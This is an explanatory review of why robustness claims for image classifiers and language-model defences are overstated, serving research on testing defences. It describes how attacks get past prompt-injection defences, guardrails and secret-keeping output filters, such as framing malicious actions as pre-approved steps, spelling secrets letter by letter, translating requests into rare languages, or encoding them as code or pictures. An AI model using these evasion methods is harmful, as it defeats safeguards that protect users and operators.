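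Adversarial training, which repeats the attack during training, is not enough if the attack is weak, as it was with thermometer encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added component probably made the training attack fail more often, so the network had fewer real weaknesses to learn from.

Adversarial training makes a model robust to the changes used in training, but that robustness may not extend to others. A network trained to resist shifts of 8 may fail at shifts of 16. WARD's developers had hardened it against adaptive attacks on text, but this did not prepare it for pop-ups with hidden destinations. Adversarial training is also hard to apply to language models. PGD is fast enough to run on every batch of pictures, but a full GCG search is far too slow to run on every batch of text.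 The attacks that are fast enough to repeat during training may be too weak to make the model much more robust.

### Defences outside the model

Progent uses a separate program to compare each action with a list of rules and block whatever the rules forbid, rather than trying to make the model resist injected instructions. Even if the model follows those instructions, the attacker still has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, or get the rules changed. Progent uses a language model to write and update the rules, and an attacker can still fool that model.

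Narisetty and colleagues aimed their attack at that part by describing the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved. They tested it three times on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average, and Progent reduced this to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time. Progent's own developers had also attacked it adaptively and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

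An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the softer wording of their adaptive attack may have made the assistant less likely to obey. The adaptive attack worked better on banking tasks (3.7% against 1.9%), while the standard one worked better on tasks in the messaging program Slack (10.8% against 4.2%). Neither succeeded in the third group of tasks, so an attacker who used the better attack for each group would have an average success rate of 4.8% across the three.

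The test also used a small model that, under attack, completed only 45% of its tasks even without Progent, and 27% with it. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company building its own security tools on the same approach, so they had an interest in the defence working even though they had not built it. They call the result preliminary and acknowledge that a stronger attack might succeed.

Deep and colleagues report an even better result for another defence outside the model, an output filter that blocks any response containing text from the model's secret instructions. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, both the filter and the program that counted the leaks looked for exact matches with that text. A response that spelled out a password letter by letter would have passed the filter and counted as safe, so the result mainly confirms that the filter blocks exact copies. Deep and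 colleagues mention the limitation of exact matching, but still describe the filter as the only defence that held.

A more ambitious design, CaMeL, has the assistant plan its actions from the user's request before it reads anything an attacker could have written, so text in an email can't add an action to the plan. Its developers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack without a successful injection, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. But CaMeL struggles with requests such as "read this email and do what it asks", where the right action depends on the untrusted text.

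Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because their attacks could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. This is a reasonable technical explanation, but five of them had also helped to build CaMeL, so its absence from their list of broken defences is not independent evidence that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such designs on tasks where the assistant's actions depend partly on what it reads. CaMeL's developers have looked for weaknesses themselves and demonstrated two ways it can still leak private information.

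## Whether incentives explain the overstated results

Most of the defences that outsiders re-tested turned out weaker than their authors had reported. We would expect this if authors gain from a weak attack, but also if strong attacks are hard to build, if conferences only see the defences that passed their authors' tests, or if few reviewers can recognise a bad test. People who re-test defences also have their own interests, which could make the original authors look worse than they are.

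Nearly all the errors favour the authors, but this isn't evidence of bias, because a faulty attack can only make a defence look better. Authors with no stake in the result would overstate robustness too.

### Attacks that are hard to build

An attacker on an image classifier has a clear goal (a wrong label), a clear limit (such as changing each pixel value by at most 8) and a loss whose gradient points towards better attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that people who attack language models have none of these. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so no loss function measures it. Researchers optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help, but a model can do that without revealing anything harmful. The attacker may usually write any text, and Rando and colleagues describe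 the available search methods as extremely inefficient and close to random search. Many of the best attacks use techniques that a program can't easily optimise, such as spreading a request over several turns of conversation.

The goal of a prompt injection is easier to define, because a test program can check, for example, whether the assistant sent the attacker's email. Finding a good injection is still hard, because the assistant may call several tools before it acts, and researchers often can't see the intermediate steps they would need to work out where an attempt failed. Some other defences are meant to survive an attacker who retrains the model. To test these, researchers have to search over the model's parameters, which can outnumber the values in its input by a thousand to one, and they have more settings to get wrong.

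If overstated results are mainly due to the difficulty of building strong attacks, authors should be trying to build them and failing. There is some evidence of this. Of the thirteen image defences that Carlini and his colleagues broke in 2020, ten came from papers that included an adaptive attack. He also reports that the authors argued at length that their defences did not just make gradient search fail, but this turned out to be all the defences did. The authors evidently knew about the problem and thought they had ruled it out.

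The difficulty of attacking defences also helps explain why testing changed over time. By 2020 nearly all new image defences came with an adaptive attack, but many later papers on language models went back to fixed lists of old prompts. Nasr and colleagues call adaptive testing of these defences "strictly worse" than testing in the image field a decade ago. Attacks became much harder to automate, while authors probably wanted good results just as much in both periods. An incentive that stayed the same can't explain the change by itself, but it can still contribute, because authors who gain nothing from breaking their own defence will cut back on testing sooner when it takes more work.

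However, difficulty is a weaker explanation when authors only ran old prompts, because they never searched for a new attack. The thirteen image defences were also broken by simpler attacks than their authors had tried, so at least in those cases the obstacle was finding the right idea rather than carrying it out.

### What the publication filter does by itself

Suppose 100 research groups each build a worthless defence and test it honestly, using an attack that has a 10% chance of failing to break it. About 90 groups break their defence and abandon it. The other ten see their defence survive and submit it to a conference. Every submitted claim is false, even though no group gave in to the temptation to weaken its test.

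The share of false claims also depends on how many sound defences there are. The last column of this table assumes that another ten groups also submit defences that work.

| Chance that a group misses the break | Worthless defences submitted, out of 100 | Worthless defences abandoned for each one submitted | False share of all submissions, with ten sound defences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 9% |
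| 10% | 10 | 9 | 50% |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 83% |
| 90% | 90 | 0.1 | 90% |

The filter can also make bad testing look more common than it is, because careful authors abandon more of their defences. If ten of the original 100 groups used an attack that always fails and the other 90 used one that always succeeds, every worthless defence submitted would have been tested with a faulty attack, even though 90% of the groups tested well. The faults that outsiders find in published attacks are therefore weak evidence of how authors usually behave.

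The same effect applies to defences that partly work. Suppose every defence has a true robust accuracy of 40%, and the authors' attacks produce estimates of 40%, 50% and 60% equally often. The estimates are then 10 points too high on average. If reviewers accept only papers that report at least 55%, every published estimate will be 60%, which is 20 points too high.

This explanation implies that authors abandon defences that nobody else sees. With a 10% chance of missing the break, they would abandon nine defences for each worthless one they submit. If each took the six months that Carlini mentions, that would be four and a half years of wasted work per submission. Many ideas fail sooner than that, but this still seems like a lot. A 50% chance of missing the break requires only one abandoned defence per submission, which is easier to believe, but the filter doesn't explain why honest authors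 would miss half the breaks.

The filter is also why authors are worse off if they break their own defence, so this explanation partly overlaps with the incentive argument. The two differ on whether that prospect affects how hard authors attack. To tell them apart, we would have to count the abandoned defences or watch authors test before they know the result.

### Too few expert reviewers

Carlini reported in 2020 that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 papers proposing defences against adversarial examples. He thinks some will be accepted by luck, because none of their reviewers knew how to evaluate them. Suppose a conference receives 75 such papers and assigns three reviewers to each at random. If half of the available reviewers are experts, each paper has a one in eight chance of getting no expert, so about nine papers would have none. If only one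 reviewer in five is an expert, about 38 would have none.

A shortage of expert reviewers explains how false claims get published, but not why authors attack their own defences too weakly. If the shortage were the only problem, authors would have no reason to attack less thoroughly, and expert reviewers would have few bad tests to catch. Carlini says that many of the defence papers researchers post online have obvious flaws and are never accepted, so weak testing is common before peer review.

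### The interests of people who attack

People who re-test defences usually want to break them. A paper showing that a dozen defences fail will get more attention than one finding that they mostly work. Nasr and colleagues say that they aim "to relay a message" that current robustness tests are misleading. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the main contributors to that paper, also co-wrote Rando and colleagues' paper on why language models are so hard to test. They may well be right, but their reputations partly depend on defences failing.

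The clearest risk is that critics choose defences they expect to break, which would inflate the share of tested defences that fail. This risk does not apply to the ICLR 2018 study, where critics could not choose which defences to test.

Researchers can also test an attack in favourable conditions. One of Zhang's examples is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants send while training a shared model. These attacks are often strongest when an update is based on a single training example, while defences have to work in broader and more realistic settings.

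Zhang also uses his count of 1.24 attack papers per defence paper as evidence that the field rewards attacks more. That ratio depends heavily on which review articles he included. Adding up the 16 reviews, with a paper counted once for each review that cites it, gives 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks reduces this to 1.10, and leaving out one review of certified defences raises it to 1.92. The count is therefore weak evidence about incentives, although his point about favourable conditions doesn't depend on it.

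Research on jailbreaks gives better evidence that attackers exaggerate. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) write that it is "perhaps more common than not" for people who develop jailbreaks to substantially overstate how well they work. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried this, the model's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The earlier paper had shown a truncated answer that seemed to contain dangerous instructions, but the full answers Souly and colleagues obtained had no usable information.

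They traced much of the exaggeration to the programs that researchers use to judge success. Five people rated how fully 1,361 answers from four models gave a malicious user what the user had asked for, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A program that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success scored the answers 0.48 higher than the human raters on average. The group's own judge, which also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, was only 0.01 higher. Using that judge, they tested 37 jailbreaks on three models with 313 forbidden requests. A few worked very well, but most scored low, usually far below the figures in the papers that introduced them.

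Jailbreak results are overstated partly because a jailbreak can make a model less competent, and a program that checks only for refusals would count the resulting bad answers as successes. Souly and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its tendency to refuse, so any drop in the quality of its answers could not be due to refusals. The jailbreaks that made other models most willing to answer tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also reduced GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

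Souly and colleagues also had a conflict of interest, since they built the judge that came out best. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators (2026)* offers some reassurance, because it compares judges on two datasets and finds that Souly and colleagues' judge does consistently well on both.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that attackers can still make an attack look far more successful by choosing how to measure it. They ran eight attacks on three open models with the same 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into little-used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a program that looks for refusals, but 2.7% of the time when judged by a language model using the instructions from Souly and colleagues. On one model, 31 of 50 selected answers just translated the request back into English. They had not checked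 the language model's judgements against people's, so the 2.7% figure may be wrong too.

The number of attempts an attack is allowed also affects its measured success. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that had one attempt per request with another that could generate up to 25 responses. The second attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When they allowed each attack five attempts, the first attack's rate was 50 points higher, although they had also changed how the second one searched. In another test, they asked one model each question 100 times without a jailbreak. For half of the questions, the model gave at least one answer that their language-model judge rated as harmful. An attack paper that allows many attempts should therefore also report the results of repeating the question without a jailbreak.

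Defence authors overstate robustness and jailbreak authors overstate attacks, so both groups make errors that favour them. The jailbreak errors are better evidence that incentives matter, because a judge can be too strict as well as too lenient. Of the seven existing judges that Souly and colleagues tested, five clearly overstated success, one was nearly accurate, and OpenAI's moderation tool understated it. Authors often chose a lenient judge when they could have chosen a strict one. But searching responses for refusals is also the easiest method, and Souly and colleagues cite a defence paper for the version they tested, whose authors had no interest in making attacks on their defended model look more successful. Souly and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the lack of a standard benchmark and don't mention incentives.

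### Why the attackers' interests matter less for a working attack

A successful attack is easier to check than a claim of robustness. Anyone with the model can run the altered picture through the classifier, see the wrong label and confirm that no pixel value has changed by more than 8. The picture shows that the classifier fails on it, even if the person who found it hoped to embarrass the authors. A reader who doubts a claim of robustness has to search for an attack, which may take weeks, and a failed search still doesn't confirm the claim.

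This reply works best for image classifiers and prompt injection, where a program can often decide whether the attack succeeded. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and people without specialist knowledge may not be able to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Readers may also be unable to repeat an attack on a commercial model, since Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it. Still, Souly and colleagues ran the Scots Gaelic attack, read the full answers and found that the original result was overstated.

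The attackers' interests are therefore a reason to doubt estimates of how many defences fail and claims about how dangerous a jailbreak is. But those interests can't explain why so many specific image classifiers gave wrong labels that their own authors had missed.

### Authors who broke or corrected their own work

Chawin Sitawarin helped to build StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. He was also one of the five main contributors to the 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, whose trained attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case. According to the paper's list of contributions, Milad Nasr developed and ran that attacker, while Sitawarin worked on the search program. So although Sitawarin's interests had changed by then, we can't tell whether he would attack his own defence harder than he did the first time.

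StruQ's original test is more informative. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) attacked their own defence in many ways, including two that search automatically for better prompts. On a Llama model, StruQ reduced the success rate of one of these from 97% to 9%. The other, GCG, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. *StruQ* reported this prominently and described the defence as "not yet fully secure". USENIX Security, a leading security conference, still accepted the paper.

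This is evidence against the strongest version of the incentive argument, in which authors who break their own defence can't publish the paper. It also suggests that weak testing is partly due to the difficulty of building strong attacks. David Wagner, another of StruQ's authors, had co-written two of the best-known papers that broke other people's image defences, so the team had relevant experience and was willing to publish bad results. Their strongest attack still fell well short of what a later group achieved with a new method and a lot of computing. However, StruQ stopped nearly all the simpler attacks, so its authors had a good result to publish alongside the bad one, unlike authors whose defence fails completely.

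The AI safety organisation Redwood Research corrected its claims about a defence in 2022. Its researchers had built a classifier to stop a language model from writing story continuations in which someone was injured. They paid people to find such continuations that the classifier missed, using software that suggested changes to the text, and trained the classifier on these examples. After this training, the average time needed to find another failure rose from 13 minutes to 26. The team initially announced that the project had succeeded in making the classifier more robust.

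Later that year, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (dmz, 2022) called the tone of the announcement "too positive" and said the team regretted giving a misleading impression. One of the researchers had used the software to help write an obviously violent continuation in about 40 minutes, and the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks it was trained on, without becoming much more robust to other attacks.

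Ziegler also describes a problem with the attackers' instructions. The team had asked them to describe an injury while getting the classifier's estimate of injury as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. He thought rewarding them for the most blatant failures would have trained the classifier better. People can therefore work hard on an attack and still miss the important failures if whoever sets the task rewards the wrong thing.

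The researchers issued the correction after their paper was published, when finding a new failure could no longer prevent publication, which fits the incentive argument. But their original figures had already shown that training only doubled the time needed for an attack, and readers had pointed this out. The researchers had overstated what the result meant, but they had not used a weak attack to get a better number. They gained nothing obvious from the correction except perhaps a reputation for honesty. Authors can care about that enough to correct themselves, although we hear only about those who issue corrections.

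These cases don't show that incentives are the main cause of overstated results. Difficulty and the publication filter could together produce most of the pattern, even if no author were influenced by the prospect of losing a paper. Incentives better explain why some authors never tried a strong attack, or questioned only the attacks that worked, as happened with the 2024 IEEE S&P defence. Incentives probably make these problems worse, but we can't tell from existing re-evaluations by how much.

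### An experiment that would isolate the incentive

An experiment could give authors and outsiders the same time, computing power, code and threat model, and have both attack the same new defence. This would be a fairer comparison than existing re-evaluations, in which outsiders worked later and with newer tools. It still wouldn't isolate the effect of incentives, because the outsiders might be better at attacking.

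Two teams could instead attack both their own defence and each other's. Let $a_{ij}$ be the robust accuracy that remains when team $i$ attacks defence $j$. The average advantage that the teams give their own defences is

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{AA}-a_{BA})+(a_{BB}-a_{AB})\big].$$

Suppose team A's attack reduces the accuracy of its own defence to 60%, and team B's attack reduces it to 40%. On team B's defence, team B's attack leaves 50% and team A's leaves 44%. The gaps are 20 and 6 percentage points, so $D$, their average, is 13. If one team is better at attacking by the same number of points on both defences, its advantage cancels out. But $D$ also depends on how well each team knows its own defence, which should help it find weaknesses and make $D$ smaller. Any wish to beat a rival would make $D$ larger.

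An experiment that changed the reward instead of the attacker would avoid these problems. A conference could recruit authors who have built a defence but not yet attacked it, and choose half of them at random. It would promise to publish the chosen authors' papers whatever the result of the attack, while the other half would face ordinary review. Both groups would get the same budget and have to submit their attacks and results. Outsiders would then attack every defence without knowing which group it came from. If enough teams took part, the two groups would have about the same skill and inside knowledge, so a difference in how many breaks the authors missed would be due to the promise of publication.

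Such an experiment would have to be large. If authors missed 50% of breaks under ordinary review and 30% when publication was guaranteed, the organisers would need about 93 breakable defences in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is more than a single conference received in 2020, so several conferences would have to take part. They would also have to include defences that authors would normally abandon, or the publication filter would distort the result again.

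## What reviewers can check

Reviewers rarely have time to attack a defence themselves, but they can often show that its authors' attack was faulty. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* compares this with refereeing a mathematical proof. A referee who finds a mistake on line 9 can reject the proof without showing that the theorem is false. A reviewer who finds a fault in the attack likewise has reason to distrust the reported accuracy, even if the defence later turns out to work.

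### Figures that cannot be right

Reviewers can make the easiest checks from the paper alone. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 can make any change that an attacker limited to 4 can make, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the limit grows. If authors report robust accuracy of 58% at a limit of 4 and 61% at a limit of 8, their attack at 8 missed successful changes they had already found at 4. The attacker may also leave a picture unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

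Carlini and colleagues add that attacks with many steps should beat one-step attacks, and that attackers who can see the gradients should beat those who can't. The reverse can happen, since a badly tuned PGD attack can do worse than one large step. It still means that the defence's authors overstated its accuracy, because they could have kept whichever attack worked on each picture.

Accuracy also has to fall to the level of guessing once the attacker can change enough. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, gives an exact limit. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), let $g$ be a picture in which every pixel is 0.5. For any picture $x$ and any pixel $j$,

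$$|x_j-0.5|\le 0.5.$$

An attacker who may shift each pixel by 0.5 can therefore turn every test picture into $g$. The classifier gives $g$ some label $c$, and it is then right only on pictures whose true label is $c$:

$$R(0.5)\le \text{share of test pictures with label } c.$$

The ten digits are almost equally common, so the limit on accuracy is about 10%, or slightly over 11% if the classifier labels the grey picture "1", the most common digit in the test set. The attack needs no gradients or knowledge of the defence. No training method can raise the limit.

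The defence at IEEE S&P 2024 whose accuracy supposedly rose from 83% to 94% under attack also failed this check. This defence, *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), filters and reconstructs each picture before classifying it. Carlini pointed out that Diallo and Patras reported an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST with shifts of 0.5, about 50 points more than any classifier can achieve. Carlini and colleagues had published the argument about the grey picture five years earlier.

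The impossible figure shows that the attack failed badly at 0.5, where it should have been easy, so a reviewer has little reason to trust the same attack at 0.3. Most MNIST papers use that lower limit, at which people can usually still read the digit and the grey picture sets no limit on accuracy. The failure at 0.5 matters even if, as a defender of the paper could argue, shifts that large are unrealistic because they can erase the digit.

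The same conference had accepted a similar paper, on a defence called AI-Guardian, a year earlier. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) attacks this defence, which Carlini chose partly because it was "obviously insecure". AI-Guardian's authors had reported that an attacker who could replace the central 90% of a picture of a digit would succeed less than 15% of the time, although that area contains nearly the whole digit. They had also reported an attack success rate of about 30% with shifts of 2.5, although a shift of 1 is enough to turn any picture into any other. Carlini's attack reduced the accuracy of their own models to 0%, and they acknowledged that it worked.

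These checks rarely raise a false alarm, but they miss many weak attacks. If an author's curve stops at a shift of 0.3, reviewers can't see whether the result at 0.5 would be impossible. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to extend the curve until the attack succeeds on every picture.

### Asking for more experiments

When the reported numbers look plausible, a reviewer can ask for experiments that test the attack. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide includes a checklist of these, and for each item they knew of several broken defences whose flaws it would have revealed. Some of the experiments give a clear warning sign when the attack is too weak.

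| Experiment | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Double the number of attack steps | Accuracy falls further |
| Run an attack that doesn't use gradients | It breaks pictures that the gradient attack missed |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes to each picture | Random changes succeed where the designed attack failed |
| Fix the random choices in a randomised defence | The attack still fails |
| Remove the protective parts of the defence and attack the rest | The attack still fails |
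| Run a newly designed attack on a defence already known to be broken | The attack fails there too |

Doubling the number of steps gives two points on an effort curve, which plots accuracy against the number of attack steps. If accuracy is still falling at the highest number tested, the authors stopped the attack too early. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel value can shift by up to 8, Carlini and colleagues expect a gradient attack with steps of 1 to level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, although they cite one case that took a million. They think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so limited computing power is a weak reason for stopping early.

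A level curve is weaker evidence than a falling one. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually stops rising after a few steps, below the value a better search can reach. If a defence makes every gradient zero, the curve stays flat at the clean accuracy even when the steps are doubled, so the defence passes the check. The curve shows whether the authors stopped a working search too early, but a reviewer also needs results from another kind of attack to see whether the search was working at all.

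The simplest alternative is to try random changes. If one in 100,000 of the permitted changes fools the classifier, 300,000 random tries have a 95% chance of finding one. Successful changes can be far rarer, so a failed random search is only weak evidence that the defence works. But if a random search succeeds where PGD failed, that is strong evidence that something is wrong with PGD or how the authors ran it.

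Carlini and colleagues begin their checklist with a warning not to follow it mindlessly, and call its items neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy every item, while the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group did not, even though it was one of the strongest defences then known. Croce and Hein later found that even papers whose authors tried to follow the guide could overstate robustness. They attribute this to the lack of a test that works reliably without tuning for each new defence.

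### Planting examples for the attack to find

When an attack finds no adversarial examples, readers can't tell whether none exist or the attack was too weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Roland Zimmermann and three colleagues address this by altering the defended network so that every test picture certainly has an adversarial example, then running the original attack on the altered network. For an ordinary classifier and a permitted shift of $\epsilon$, the test works as follows.

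1. Keep all of the network except its last layer. This part, $f^*$, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features.
2. Around a test picture $x$, draw many random pictures well inside the limit and at least one exactly at the limit, with a gap between the two groups.
3. Train a new last layer that gives $x$ and the inner pictures the label 0 and the pictures at the limit the label 1. Skip $x$ if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
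4. Run the authors' attack on the new two-class network, starting from $x$. The pictures at the limit are permitted and have a different label, so the attack has something to find.
5. Repeat this for many pictures. The score is the share on which the attack succeeds, and 0.95 is the pass mark.

The test keeps $f^*$ because most of these defences operate there. If $f^*$ masks the gradients, it will usually mask them in the altered network too, and the attack will miss the planted examples.

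Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original attacks had all been too weak. It flagged eleven, and the low scores led to new findings about two that nobody had previously broken.

One was a training method that used a second network as a teacher. Its authors' attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example in 96% of cases. Zimmermann and colleagues read the code and found that some averages inside the network kept changing during the attack when they should have stayed fixed. They corrected this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the accuracy of the real defence fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

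The other defence used a detector to reject altered pictures. The test for detectors has two versions: the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in one, and a planted example that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack designed to get past the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

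The test missed two weak attacks. One tried to move each picture away from the label the classifier had given it, even when that label was wrong, so on some misclassified pictures it corrected the classifier's mistake. The test could not reveal this flaw in the attack because the altered network always labels the starting picture correctly. The other attack passed because the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded over 75% of the time.

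All thirteen original attacks were weak, so these results show how often the test catches a weak attack, but not how often it flags a good one. Of the stronger attacks that later broke the same defences, nine passed the test and four failed, which gives some idea of the false alarm rate. The four that failed had also greatly reduced the measured accuracy, so an attack can break a defence and still miss many examples.

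Authors can also adjust how hard the test is. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An author with a weak attack could keep making the test easier until the attack passes. To prevent this, Zimmermann and colleagues compare the attack's score with the score from random guessing with about the same number of tries. An attack score of 0.96 is informative if random guessing scores 0.10, but means almost nothing if guessing scores 0.90, so a reviewer should ask for both scores.

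### A standard attack

AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein ran on Mądry's network, has no settings for authors to choose. Two of the four are improved forms of PGD that start with steps twice as large as the permitted shift. At fixed checkpoints, the program halves the step size and restarts from the best picture found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled.

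One of these two uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Suppose the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 3 and 1. The loss is $-(9-3)/(9-1)=-0.75$. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the loss is still $-0.75$ and the attack still has a gradient to follow, whereas cross-entropy would be almost flat.

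The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes 5,000 queries without using gradients, so a defence that only masks gradients may not stop it. One defence that Zimmermann and colleagues studied had an accuracy of 32.32% under its authors' own PGD, 8.16% under AutoAttack's improved PGD, and 0.71% under FAB. An author who ran only the improved PGD would still have overstated the defence's accuracy.

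Croce and Hein ran the same program, AutoAttack, on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower accuracy than the original authors had reported in all but two cases, and a version that needs slightly more compute did so in all but one. For 13 classifiers the reduction was more than 10%. Croce and Hein didn't study each classifier to find its weak point, so many of the original authors could have found the same errors if such a program had existed.

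Requiring an AutoAttack result removes much of the discretion that makes the conflict of interest dangerous, because authors can no longer choose a convenient loss or stop the search when the figure looks good. But because the attack is fixed, authors who keep whichever version of a defence scores best against it may select one that obstructs AutoAttack rather than a robust one.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard also allows for stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models by then and gave each model's accuracy under both AutoAttack and the best attack known. Someone who breaks a listed model with a specially designed attack can therefore correct the second figure without changing the standard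 test.

### Reading and running the code

Some faults are almost impossible to find without the code. A reader could tell from Sabre's figures that the attack was faulty, but could find the cause only in the attack code. The attack used BPDA's substitute gradient for Sabre's filtering step, where the real gradient worked better. Carlini's first one-line change removed the substitute.

Diallo and Patras then added a component that included a rounding step. BPDA was the right tool for that step, but this time the attack program didn't use it. In a separate paper on the case, Carlini (2024) reports that adding BPDA to the attack reduced accuracy to "below baseline levels".

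Diallo and Patras said that the component wasn't fundamental to their method and that they had lacked the space to describe it in the paper. Carlini answered that these claims are inconsistent. If the component isn't needed, the defence should withstand attacks without it, but it doesn't. If the component is needed, the paper should have described it. The conference's reviewers had approved a paper that left out a component its authors now relied on.

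Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the full code and the exact trained model behind the published results. They also ask for a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a single input. Such a script lets an outsider connect a different attack without first working out how the defence fits together, though authors usually care more about code that processes thousands of images quickly.

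Some conferences have an artefact review, in which volunteers run the authors' code and check that it gives the results in the paper. This can expose missing files and invented figures. It is much less useful for detecting a weak attack, because a faulty attack program will fail in the same way again and reproduce the inflated accuracy. The volunteers would learn more by running an attack the authors hadn't chosen, such as AutoAttack or one that turns every picture grey.

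People who claim to have broken a defence should release their code too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* documents an attack program that was supposed to shift pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 but shifted some by up to 160, which is enough to turn any picture grey. When the attack stayed within the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. A reviewer can catch this error with a few lines of code that find the largest difference between the altered pictures and the originals.

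### Proofs instead of attacks

With a certified defence, authors report the share of pictures they can prove safe from any permitted change, so they have no attack to run too weakly. If they do a poor job of the proof, they certify fewer pictures and understate the robustness of their own defence. This reverses the incentive they have when they run an attack, because they now have to work harder on the measurement to publish a good figure.

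A reviewer still has to check the proof and the program that applies it. An attack can help, because if it succeeds on even one certified picture, the proof or the program is wrong.

Certificates are hard to obtain, so they have not replaced attacks. Carlini and colleagues explain that the methods available in 2019 mostly worked on networks designed for them, and that proving robustness for an arbitrary network was often impractical even at modest sizes. The best uncertified defences also seemed to resist far larger changes to the input than certified ones did. In 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues still judged certified defences less robust than adversarial training. But these comparisons use proven robustness for certified defences and estimated robustness for the others, and a stronger attack could still lower the estimates.

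Authors can also choose a limit on the attacker's changes so small that no real attacker would keep to it, or certify resistance to pixel changes when the likely attack is to rotate the picture. A certificate removes the temptation to attack weakly, but reviewers still have to judge whether the threat model covers attacks worth defending against.

### A good attack in a flattering set-up

All these checks test whether an attack is strong enough and stays within the rules. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, describe an overstatement that all of them can miss. They studied guardrails, separate filters that either block a request or pass it on to the language model. The model can also refuse harmful requests itself, but researchers usually report only the combined result of the guardrail and the model.

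Attackers often encode a request to hide its meaning, for example by rewriting it as program code. In real use, a guardrail receives only the encoded text. In a test, the researchers also have the original request, and their program may give the guardrail that instead. Zhang, Guan and colleagues compared these two cases and a third, in which the attacker puts the request in a picture. They used one text-only guardrail, WildGuard, and two open models that accept text and pictures, with 100 requests for each combination of model and encoding.

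| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail, out of 100 | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The encoded attack | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Without the guardrail, the encoded attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time. When the guardrail read what the attacker had sent, the rate was 9 to 20 points lower, at 25% to 48%. When it read the original request instead, the same attacks succeeded 1% of the time. A reviewer could ask for twice as many attempts or a better search and still not notice that the guardrail had received information no real guardrail would have.

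The same thing happened with ECSO, a defence that has the model check its own answer and, if necessary, write a new one from a description of the attached picture. On the two open models, reading the original request made ECSO look 12 to 36 points better, compared with 24 to 47 points for WildGuard. On one commercial model, its biggest apparent benefit fell from 63 points to a statistically insignificant 3. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues varied what each stage of ECSO read, they found that it was no better at detecting attacks. Most of the apparent benefit came from the stage that writes the new answer, because that stage was answering the original request, which was in plain language and which the model readily refused, instead of the encoded attack.

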